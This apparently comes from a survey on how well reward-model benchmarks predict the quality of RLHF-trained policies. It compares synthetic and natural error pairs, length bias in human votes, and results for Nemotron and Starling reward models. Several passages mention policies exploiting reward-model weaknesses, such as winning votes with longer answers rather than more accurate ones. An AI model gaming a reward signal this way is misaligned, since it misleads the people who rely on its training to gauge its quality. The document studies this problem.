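The same researchers also argue against synthetic pairs. When designers edit a good response or alter its prompt to create a bad one, they decide what mistakes look like, and a policy's real mistakes may look different. Frick and colleagues found that among their nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. This result casts doubt on RewardBench as a whole, not specifically on its adversarial pairs. They had also picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a correlation over such a narrow range can easily be negative by chance.

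Malik and colleagues tested planted errors more directly while building Factuality, comparing errors that models made naturally with errors that models had been instructed to make. Natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, so a test made only of planted errors would overstate their ability. But reward models' scores on the different versions of the test were highly correlated, with correlations above 0.85. Planted errors may therefore be good enough for comparing reward models on factuality, even if they give the wrong accuracy.

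Adversarial pairs in which the worse response is longer are probably not rare in practice either. PPE's length baseline matched 59.8% of the votes, so people must have preferred the shorter response in roughly 40% of the pairs. Even the best scorer on these pairs, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was right on only 62.7% of them, and Starling-RM-34B was right on 39.2%. RM-Bench's Hard pairs in chat are unusual in how much longer the wrong answers can be.

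But higher accuracy on those votes did not lead to a more popular policy. Nemotron was the best of the nine at recognizing a better short response, yet its policy finished last. This may be due as much to the voters as to the reward models, because a policy that learns to write longer answers can win votes without becoming more accurate. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on the tests with checkable answers remained as predictive as before.

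Shang and colleagues tested another version of the rarity argument. If accuracy predicts training results poorly because benchmarks contain responses the policy would hardly ever write, giving those responses less weight should improve the predictions. They weighted each test item by how likely the starting policy was to produce its responses, but the predictions didn't consistently improve. Rare responses were therefore probably not the main problem in their experiments, though a response that is rare at the start can become common in a long training run.

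None of these experiments shows what happens under strong optimization, where accuracy on adversarial subsets should matter most. A better test would be to train many policies with PPO well past their best checkpoint, using reward models with similar ordinary accuracy but different adversarial accuracy. Until someone runs that test, a developer can have people label the highest-scoring responses from a partly trained policy to see which of the reward model's weaknesses the policy has begun to exploit.
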